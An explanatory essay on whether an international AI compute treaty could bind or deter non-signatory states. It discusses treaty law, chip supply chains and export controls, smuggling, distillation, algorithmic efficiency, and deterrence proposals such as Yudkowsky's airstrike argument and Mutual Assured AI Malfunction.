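# Could an international AI compute treaty bind or deter states that refuse to sign?

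## What would an AI compute treaty ask of states that do not sign it?

An AI compute treaty would be an agreement between states to cap or monitor compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. None exists, but researchers and campaign groups have drafted several since 2023, mostly because they fear that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe. Some drafts aim to stop the development of superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to build it safely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews these proposals and adds its own, based on a compute threshold.

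Every treaty proposal has to account for holdouts, which are states that refuse to join or that join and later leave. If the members stop AI development and a capable holdout continues, the members have given up their lead and the danger remains.

### Why the drafts count chips

Building an advanced AI model takes algorithms, data and chips. Anyone can copy algorithms and data and send them across a border, but chips are expensive physical objects. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that states could check limits on training because frontier development takes thousands of costly, specialised chips. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. One Nvidia H100, an AI chip that first shipped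 in 2022, draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city, and satellites can spot its transmission lines.

The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, and that of a chip cluster is the number of H100 chips with the same capacity, or H100-equivalents. At half its peak speed, in a low-precision number format, an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second. A thousand of them therefore need about a million seconds, or 12 days, to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level above which the MIRI team would ban training. The table gives Scher and colleagues' figures for other cluster sizes and their view of how hard each cluster would be to find.

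| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Difficulty of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | about 3 hours | easy |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | probably still fairly easy |
| 1,000 | about 3 hours | 12 days | unclear |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | challenging |

The middle row is awkward for any treaty because almost any government could afford a thousand H100s. At the 2025 price that the team gives, $500,000 for 16 chips, they would cost about $31 million, less than one modern fighter jet. A government could use them to break the limit in two weeks, on a cluster that foreign intelligence might miss. The resulting model would have been trained with slightly less compute than DeepSeek-V3, which the team places near the state of the art in August 2025, and would be far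 from superintelligence. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low to leave a margin, but that margin shrinks as algorithms become more efficient and need less compute to reach a given level of capability.

### Who might stay out

Holdouts differ in what they could build alone and in what others could do to them. Three kinds need separate treatment:

- **A small state with few chips.** It has no chip industry and must import whatever it wants to train on.
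- **A middle power.** It already has large data centres, or it holds a key place in the supply chain. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and South Korea to two of the three main makers of the memory that AI chips need.
- **The United States or China.** These two lead in AI, and most schemes for putting pressure on anyone else depend on their markets, their technology or their armed forces.

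### What a treaty can do in law

The general rule, in Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), is that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state that is not party to it, unless that state consents. Under Article 35, such a state takes on an obligation only by expressly accepting it in writing. A clause that forbids "all states" to train large models would therefore bind only the signatories.

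A government can consent to a treaty's terms without signing it. This matters for Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI processors, because its diplomatic status makes ordinary membership difficult. Scher and colleagues suggest using the same arrangement for chips that Taiwan already has under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors through a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

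The important exception is the United Nations Security Council, whose decisions UN members agree in the Charter to carry out. Under Chapter VII, the Council can impose sanctions or authorise force against a state whatever treaties that state has signed. It imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after the country had left the NPT and tested a nuclear weapon. But such a resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The Council could therefore act against a small state, or a middle power with no protector among the five, but not against the United States or China, or against Britain or France, which are middle powers with vetoes.

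Without such a resolution, a compute treaty can regulate only how its members treat non-member states: what they sell to them, what they buy from them, whom they let work there, and, at the extreme, whether they attack them. The main designs differ mostly in how far down this list they go.

### Certification and market access

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) relies on trade restrictions. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, not firms, for having adequate AI rules and the capacity to enforce them. One rule might require a licence for any model above a compute threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP. The MIRI team's 2025 proposal would ban models above the same threshold. Members would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to export chips, models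 and other AI inputs to those states.

Civil aviation already works roughly like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether a country meets international safety standards, and it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States if the country falls short. Nobody forces the country to comply, but it has a reason to because its airlines want the routes.

Treaties often go unenforced because punishing a violator also harms the punisher, so each member would prefer that another did it. Trager and colleagues propose requiring a state to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it could get a certificate. Enforcement would then happen by default, and members would need to act together to avoid it. They acknowledge that if a key market left, the remaining members might loosen the requirement one after another, and that the departure of only a few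 such markets could cause the strict version to collapse.

The pressure these rules put on a state that refuses to sign would depend on the state. A small state with no AI industry has few AI exports to lose, but it buys its chips and models abroad, and certification would be a small burden because the proposed organisation could monitor local firms on its behalf. Most such states would probably sign. A state already under heavy sanctions has little trade left to protect, so it has much less reason to sign. Middle powers whose economies depend on technology exports have the most to lose and seem the most likely to give in. The coalition's leverage would come mostly from control over access to the US and Chinese markets. If either country stayed out, many third countries could trade with it instead, and the threat of exclusion would be much weaker.

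Customs officers can inspect a machine more easily than they can trace which AI system helped to design it, and the authors accept that software would need new kinds of control. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, not systems built under direct state authority for military or intelligence purposes. A government could therefore take its largest project outside the scheme by moving it into the defence ministry, whether or not the state had a certificate.

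### A Narrow Path

*A Narrow Path*, published by the campaign group ControlAI in 2024, sets out a three-phase plan to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. In the first phase, Safety, countries pass laws and create domestic institutions that keep anyone from developing AI that humans cannot control. The second, Stability, adds international institutions strong enough to survive rivalry between states and "rogue development by state and non-state actors". The third, Flourishing, is for the science of AI that stays under human control.

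ControlAI's plan starts with national laws and creates international bodies later. ControlAI expects the first phase, if countries carry it out correctly, to stop anyone from building superintelligence for two decades. National laws apply only in the countries that pass them, so this claim assumes that every state able to build superintelligence has already passed such laws. A holdout with large data centres would defeat the first phase before the international bodies existed. ControlAI also wants states to coordinate the response without any single power imposing it, which is in tension with coercing a state that refuses.

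The group's founder, Andrea Miotti, had earlier co-written a more conventional text, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Its main provision is a worldwide ban on developing AI systems above a compute limit, but under the third-state rule the ban would bind only states that ratified the treaty.

### The MIRI draft

The fifteen-article draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 requires much more of members and allows them to do much more to non-members.

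Members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they would hand over the code and data in advance, and on-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve each run in writing. A lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models, because developers have released many of them publicly and no one can recall them. Within 120 days, members would also bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared, monitored sites.

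An Executive Council runs the agreement. It begins with two members, the United States and China, and acts only when they agree. The two can also amend the treaty without a vote of the other parties. This is a lot to ask of a middle power, because foreign officials could veto its medium-sized training runs under rules that two other governments can rewrite. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a parallel text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead has a fifteen-member council that decides most questions by majority. Five seats go to the permanent members of the Security Council, and the other ten are elected. That would suit middle powers better, but small states might prefer the two-power version, because only Council members pay for its regular budget, while the fifteen-seat version charges all parties.

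Article I of the draft allows only members to own or operate AI chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. Article VI adds a presumption against selling AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. How much this would achieve depends on the few firms that control the critical stages of production. A less conspicuous clause goes further, barring members from selling non-members any other advanced chips, or the machines to make them, unless the coalition's technical body authorises and tracks the sale. The draft defines "advanced" as anything made on a 28-nanometre process or better, a technology that dates from around 2011, so the clause covers the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. If the technical body withheld permission, the clause would amount to an embargo on a non-member's electronics industry.

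Outsiders could still rent computing time on monitored chips inside the coalition. Scher and colleagues mention banning these rentals, and outsiders' access to AI models over the internet, as possible next steps.

**Denial of help.** Under Article VIII, members and the people and firms under their jurisdiction may not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited AI research, or supply tools for it. MIRI's separate post on non-member states explains that these duties also apply abroad, so a researcher who moved to a non-member state to continue such work would risk arrest. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ roughly 5,000 research staff and think the group critical to frontier work is probably in the hundreds. A rich middle power could realistically try to hire a useful share of them.

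**Inducements.** Members keep the right to make and use AI chips under supervision, which the draft presents as a reason in itself to join. MIRI adds access to the coalition's own clusters for beneficial uses, and technical help and cost-sharing for poorer countries. Members would also ban imports of AI services from non-members. The same post explains why states might still refuse. Small countries have the least money and the weakest intelligence services for the monitoring that comes with membership. Firms in non-member states could undercut competitors that bear the costs of compliance, and those competitors would then lobby their own governments against joining.

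MIRI calls membership "vital" for countries that already hold very large numbers of AI chips, because export controls don't affect those chips, which will keep working until they wear out. It expects these countries to join because they depend on trade with the United States or China. That seems plausible for most of them, but the prediction is untested because their governments have not yet had to choose.

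Under Article XII of the draft, members should first try trade restrictions or sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. If those fail, or in an emergency, they may take what the draft calls Protective Actions: sabotaging a project by cyber attack, seizing chip clusters, or using military force to disable or destroy AI hardware. Any such action must be necessary and proportionate, come with a public statement of its purpose, and end once the threat is gone. The draft rules out annexation and regime change. A single member may act on "credible evidence", and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. Because the Council works by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself.

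MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 states that signatories have no duty to enforce the ban on non-signatories. They must only "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures by others. In practice, this leaves enforcement to the members that are willing and able to do it.

Under Article II, members must assume that any AI development that exceeds the Article IV limits without the technical body's authorisation is aimed at superintelligence. Article XII applies to members and non-members alike. Together, these clauses mean a non-member could face sanctions, and eventually attack, for training a model of a size that was ordinary in 2025, whatever the model was for. The treaty cannot legally bind non-members, but under its terms members would treat them much as if they were bound.

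Members can promise one another not to regard a Protective Action as aggression, but a holdout has made no such promise and, however the treaty is worded, keeps its protection under the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. Scher and colleagues base their case on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter, which refers to a state that suffers an armed attack. Lawyers disagree about how imminent an attack must be before a state may strike first, but a training run that might some day lead to a dangerous system is a much more distant threat than the usual examples. Without a Security Council resolution, a strike on a holdout's data centre would probably be unlawful, even if every member of the coalition approved.

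**Withdrawal.** A member may leave under Article XV if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, a condition common in arms control treaties. It must give twelve months' notice. During that year it must ship its covered chip clusters and chipmaking equipment to places the Council approves, or destroy them under supervision, and after it leaves it remains exposed to Article XII. A state that leaves in order to race has good reason not to disarm, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that penalties did not stop North Korea after it left the NPT. They raise stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a licence. These would work without the departing state's cooperation, but the draft does not require them.

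### What the draft assumes about China

The case for reaching beyond the signatories rests on two rough estimates by Scher and colleagues. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in "a couple of years". Both estimates cover only the time needed to reach today's frontier, and they say it is unclear how much longer superintelligence would take. China's participation would therefore extend the pause more than any other single country's, but whether the pause lasts beyond those couple of years depends on the middle powers.

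Scher and colleagues believe that the United States and China together could draw in nearly all other states and suppress AI development in the rest. They may be right, but their draft doesn't provide for either country declining to join. The draft makes China a founding member of the Executive Council. Chinese inspectors must approve every monitored training run, China must consent to every challenge inspection and every amendment, and its intelligence services do half of the independent verification assigned to the two powers. Scher and colleagues also wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt.

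## Could withholding chips stop a state outside the treaty?

A ban on selling AI chips to non-members works only if they cannot make the chips themselves or buy or borrow them elsewhere. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that suppliers can exclude particular buyers because a few firms dominate each stage of production.

### The supply chain

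Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that train AI models but has no factories of its own. TSMC prints the designs onto silicon, mostly in Taiwan. It prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML sells. ASML depends on mirrors from Germany and light sources from California. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM.

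Researchers call a stage of chip production a chokepoint if denying it to a buyer stops the whole chain. For example, a government could pay for a chip factory but be unable to get an EUV machine for it. The United States also claims authority over chips made in other countries. Under its foreign direct product rule, a factory abroad needs an American licence to sell certain chips if it made them with American software or equipment, which nearly every advanced factory uses.

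Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for a superintelligence project if the world had first decommissioned its AI chips and the industry that makes them. Their draft treaty keeps both the chips and the industry, so a state outside it that has its own chips could build that infrastructure much sooner.

A small state has no substitute for imported chips, and refusing to sell to it costs the suppliers almost nothing. A middle power with large data centres would keep the chips it has and lose only replacements and growth. If the Netherlands or South Korea refused to sign, each side could cut off the other's supplies, although a coalition that wanted less compute could tolerate a shortage of new AI chips better than one racing to build more. If the United States refused, the members could do little to it, because it controls the chip designs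 and much of the software. China makes some AI chips itself and refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths (Graylin and Rosenwasser 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*), so it could retaliate by withholding materials from earlier in the supply chain.

### Pax Silica

No government controls every stage of the chip supply chain, so the supplier states would have to act together. The main current attempt to organise them is Pax Silica, a group that the United States launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI. Ten governments signed its San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*).

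The Netherlands, home of ASML, and Taiwan, home of TSMC, are both missing from that list. The Dutch government had signed the group's original declaration in June, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (2026). Taiwan takes part without signing, according to Focus Taiwan (2026). The Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were due to sign the November text within days, according to 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese news article relaying the Financial Times. An account from 24 November still put the number of signatories at ten.

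According to the same article, the November declaration sets out principles and working groups but no common list of controlled technologies and no binding export controls. Some EU governments had objected that its definitions were too broad and might give Washington too much say over European policy. The negotiators also disagreed about the word "superintelligence". According to a footnote in the final text, some participants take it to mean simply artificial intelligence. A treaty that banned superintelligence would need a much firmer definition.

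The European Commission joined the original initiative, which is not legally binding, on the understanding that the EU would keep its access to advanced chips. Agence Europe's *EU member states set to authorise Commission to have EU join* reports that the Commission planned to ask the United States to confirm this "without any export restrictions". Europe therefore joined partly to make sure nobody would withhold chips from it.

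Pax Silica shows that the United States can bring most of the supplier states together, but the pact is meant to help its members build more AI and depend less on China. China's Foreign Ministry responded that nobody should form exclusive blocs in AI, according to Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*. The MIRI draft would need the same suppliers to work with China and give up sales to limit AI.

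Even a single government has struggled to make its firms give up sales. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, explain why American controls have swung between strict and lax. In 1960 the federal government paid for 65% of the country's research and development, so technology firms had good reason not to anger it. By 2024 its share was 19%, and many of the same kinds of firms depended on Chinese customers instead. In 2022 Chinese orders made up more than 20% of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm. Bloomfield and Gordon propose compensating the affected industries for stricter controls with tax credits. If the holdout were a large market, a treaty meant to last for decades would probably need something similar, since firms would otherwise keep lobbying to reopen it.

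### Smuggling and renting

The United States has tried to keep advanced AI chips out of China since October 2022. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up there anyway. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including the rest of the server and its cooling, that much power would run roughly a million H100s (author's arithmetic).

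Nanos and colleagues draw part of their evidence from public trade statistics, in which they count at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. China reports importing 75 times more server value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending to China. Part of this gap arises because China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it was shipped, so a server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China appears only in the Chinese figures. The customs category also includes general-purpose servers, which China can buy legally. But the shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, far too high for general-purpose servers. The statistics are strong evidence of large-scale smuggling, but the 1.5-gigawatt total depends on SemiAnalysis's own data.

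A much smaller leak could make a compute treaty fail. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's stock. A thousand H100s would be 0.1% of the million above, but they would be enough to pass the draft's training limit within a month. A small state has fewer front companies and trading partners than China, but it would need far fewer chips.

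A company can also use chips without importing them, by renting time in a foreign data centre. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of Aivres, a California server maker. Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, and Chinese customers including ByteDance and Alibaba ultimately used the servers. Aivres is not on the Entity List, the American trade blacklist, although its Chinese parent, Inspur, has been since 2023. Nvidia responded that it does not support diversion and sells only to well-known partners that help it comply with the rules.

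On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US office that runs export controls, issued an interim rule, which Nanos and colleagues treat as part of a wider American escalation. Suppliers are already avoiding overseas data centres that might serve Chinese customers. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have paused related loans. In early December, however, a Chinese company could still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

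A coalition should find it easier to stop a holdout from renting chips than from smuggling them. A holdout can keep using smuggled chips until they wear out, but a cloud provider can close a customer's account the same day, as long as the provider knows who the customer is and its own government has joined the treaty.

### Chips that report their location

A supplier that cannot prevent resale may still be able to detect it, for example by timing how long a chip takes to answer a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in and sends it back. Signals travel about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur and the chip is 50 kilometres away, the round trip takes half a millisecond plus processing time. If someone has moved the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres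 away, the round trip takes at least 25 milliseconds by fibre. The owner can add a delay to make the chip seem further away, but nobody can speed up the signal enough to make a chip in Shenzhen seem to be in Malaysia.

The method fails if someone extracts the key and uses it in another device. An owner can also disconnect the chip, and the supplier then learns only that it is missing. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) discusses a stronger mechanism, in which a chip needs a regularly renewed licence to keep working, so a disconnected chip would eventually stop working.

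The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require location verification on advanced chips that need an export licence and make sellers report suspected diversion. Nvidia argued in an August 2025 post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that built-in remote controls would give hackers a permanent weakness to attack and damage trust in American technology. This is a serious objection to licences that can shut a chip down, but a weaker one to a timing check, which need not control the chip. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had itself built location software that customers could choose to install.

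In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking. Any tracking scheme faces a commercial problem, since buyers who fear foreign control have a reason to look for another supplier.

Scher and colleagues warn that these measures are at an early stage and that owners could probably evade them if nobody knew where the chips were. An owner could, for example, refuse to install the new firmware. Scher and colleagues conclude that inspectors must first find existing chips and have physical access to them, which a holdout would not allow. Location checks could therefore help keep new chips from reaching a small state, but would do little about the chips a middle power or China already has.

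### What DeepSeek showed

A holdout would need fewer chips if it could train good models with less compute. The usual example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests in January 2025. DeepSeek built R1 on its V3 model, which it reported training in about two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800s for roughly $5.6 million. Nvidia designed the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, to comply with the export rules of the time.

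DeepSeek said in its report that the $5.6 million left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also priced the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them, so it was not the cost of building such a company from nothing. Scher and colleagues estimated that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the limit in their draft. DeepSeek thus showed that a skilled team could come close to the frontier with about two thousand export-grade chips, which many middle powers could afford, but it did not show that anyone could do so within the treaty's limit.

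Graylin and Rosenwasser think the controls backfired. They say three years of restrictions did not hold China back and may have pushed its companies to develop cheaper, open models. By mid-2026 they placed DeepSeek and four other Chinese model families at or near the frontier, and Chinese open models had about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that directs users' requests to different models. These figures are good evidence that the models are useful and popular, but low prices do not show how much compute developers used for training.

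Dario Amodei, chief executive of DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, took the opposite view in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He argued that V3 fitted a trend of falling training costs and resembled American models seven to ten months older. On this view, a company that gets more from each chip will still want more chips, so withholding them still hurts it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

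Bloomfield and Gordon also find that recent Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months, but they attribute the small gap partly to American chips, which Chinese firms stockpiled legally or used through the cloud. If they are right, China shows what happens under a leaky embargo. Nobody has yet tested a tight one on a country with as many good AI researchers.

### Copying the coalition's models

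Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This takes much less compute than developing the same abilities from raw data, and the developer needs only an account with the company that runs the stronger model.

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Chinese officials had reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quoted one American official who considered distillation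 the main reason for the narrower gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Pao lists distillation among the planned subjects of the September talks between the two governments.

A coalition could close foreigners' accounts, but the one large attempt so far went badly. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the company could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The next day the Chinese company Z.ai released a model that anyone could download, advertising that no border would limit access to it. The United States lifted its order after 18 days. Holdouts would lose the alternative of new Chinese models if China joined the coalition, but if it refused, it could supply every other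 holdout.

Distillation is less useful for getting ahead than for catching up. If all coalition members stopped at a fixed level, a holdout could copy their models to reach roughly that level, but would need its own research and compute to go further. A small state might get a capable model this way and still have no plausible way to build superintelligence. China, or a middle power with large data centres, would save time and have more compute left for going beyond the coalition's level.

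### Sixteen chips and better algorithms

Improvements in algorithmic efficiency also weaken a chip embargo, though more slowly. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance fell by about a factor of three each year. Scher and colleagues point out that the smallest cluster inspectors must find therefore shrinks at the same rate.

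The draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, 16 of them perform 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second, so they need about 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or five years, to reach 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's figure is two years because it assumes a faster, lower-precision format and 50% utilisation. If methods improve threefold a year, then after three years the same capability takes 1/27 of the compute, and if they improve tenfold a year, it takes 1/1,000. The table gives the author's arithmetic.

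| Years of progress | Training time at 3-fold a year | Training time at 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 years | 5 years |
| 1 | 20 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 203 days | 18 days |
| 3 | 68 days | under 2 days |

The calculation doesn't show that 16 chips could soon train a frontier model, because it holds capability fixed at the level 10^24 FLOP can reach at the start. It also assumes that a small cluster benefits from new methods as much as a large one does, which may overstate the small cluster's gains. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), found that much of the measured improvement appears only at large scale.

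However, the threefold rate describes the years before 2024, and progress may have sped up since. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR analysed OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. In *Interpreting a Recent Acceleration in Pretraining Loss*, METR calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. Loss can also fall because a company uses more compute or better data, so this is not a sevenfold gain in efficiency and cannot go straight into the table. But the acceleration does make the threefold rate a poor basis for a treaty meant to last decades.

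A steady decline in the compute needed would give the coalition time to lower its thresholds, but a sudden drop might not. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. Scher and colleagues worry most about such jumps, and about approaches other than deep learning that might need far less compute. They also expect that home computers would eventually become dangerous if ordinary progress continued, and they do not think governments should monitor those computers even if they could.

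They propose restricting the research itself, and argue that inspectors could check compliance because relatively few people have the necessary skills. Such a ban would slow a small state that depends on ideas from American and Chinese laboratories. It would have less effect on a middle power with good universities, and little effect on China, which has its own researchers and enough compute for large experiments.

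The research ban binds only members, so a holdout's scientists could keep looking for better methods and publish what they found, which would reduce the number of chips every other holdout needed. The coalition could lower its thresholds in response, but a chip embargo would not stop holdouts from using the published methods.

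## Could the threat of sanctions, sabotage or attack deter a state outside the treaty?

A coalition that could not keep chips away from a holdout might still threaten to punish it or wreck its projects. Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by making the act look too harmful to them or too likely to fail. David Abecassis lists the requirements in *Refining MAIM*, a MIRI essay that presents his own views, not the institute's. There must be a red line that the target has to cross to reach the forbidden goal, and both sides must understand where it is. The threatening state must be able to detect a violation in time and have the means to respond. The target must believe that the threatening state will respond, care about the consequences, and expect to lose more than it could gain.

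A threat can deter by denial or by punishment. Denial makes the training run fail, for example by bombing the data centre before the run ends. Punishment, such as cutting off trade, harms the country even if the run succeeds.

### Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, replied in TIME that six months was far too short. He expected that if anyone built superhuman AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would die, including people in countries that had banned it. He therefore argued that a ban had to be worldwide, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster, he wrote, members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

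His conclusion depends heavily on that prediction. Nuclear war is the smaller danger if a data centre would almost certainly kill everyone, but a government that put the chance at a few per cent could reasonably decide that bombing a nuclear power was more dangerous than letting the data centre run.

When a reporter raised Yudkowsky's prediction of human extinction at a White House briefing, the press secretary laughed, according to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that he wanted to threaten countries with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky answered on 31 March that he meant conventional strikes, and that he would accept the risk that the other country might retaliate with nuclear weapons. He wanted the allies to announce their intentions clearly beforehand, because he thought both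 world wars had started partly through misunderstandings about who would fight.

Yudkowsky also distinguished a state enforcing a treaty from a private person attacking a company. He returned to this distinction in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, written after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Under a treaty, a government can learn the rules and avoid an attack by following them, whereas a company can't be sure of avoiding private violence that way. He also argued that such violence would not slow AI, because other companies would buy the chips and hire the researchers.

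### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence that requires neither a treaty nor a coalition. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.

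They reason that a state that built superintelligence could dominate its rivals if it kept control of it, and could destroy them if it lost control. Either prospect gives the rivals a reason to sabotage the project, and they have several ways to do so.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages and hacking their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing models, quietly degrading training runs, making chips fail more often |
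| Open cyberattack | Deleting code, attacking a data centre's cooling or power supply |
| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or its power plant |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, or threatening assets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues think that physical attacks would probably be unnecessary and that states could not protect a large project at reasonable cost. An underground data centre might take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in. Because this vulnerability already exists, they believe states only have to recognise it for deterrence to begin.

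They propose measures to keep the standoff stable. Governments would tell one another which actions would provoke which responses, and would agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. They would build large data centres away from cities and let rivals inspect them, so that nobody attacked one that was only serving ordinary customers. Better cyber weapons would reduce the need for missiles. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept that the more stable versions of MAIM include verification and enforcement, which makes those versions more like a treaty.

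MAIM is mainly a plan for the United States and China, the two states a treaty could do least about if they refused to sign. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that small hostile states and terrorists would respond predictably to threats, so for them the plan relies on denying them chips.

### Seeing the line in time

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that counting assets such as chips and data centres shows a foreign intelligence service only part of a rival's progress. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials from two American administrations because its gains came partly from better algorithms. Work spread over many laboratories is even harder to track, and a sudden breakthrough might leave no time to respond.

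Underestimating or overestimating a rival's AI progress could be disastrous. The United States might not notice a new model design until it was too late. It might also see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack. A government that fears being attacked on such evidence has a reason to strike first. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because of weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, even though it had been watching Iraq for more than a decade.

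Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would improve visibility. They are probably right that MAIM did not create the problem, but a threat still cannot deter a state that expects to hide its project.

Analysts also disagree about where to draw the red line. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a missile launch is unmistakable, while AI improves gradually, so a state could approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems design their successors without people. They add that the line need not be exact. For example, the United States has said only vaguely which cyberattacks it might answer with nuclear weapons, yet no rival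 has taken down its power grid.

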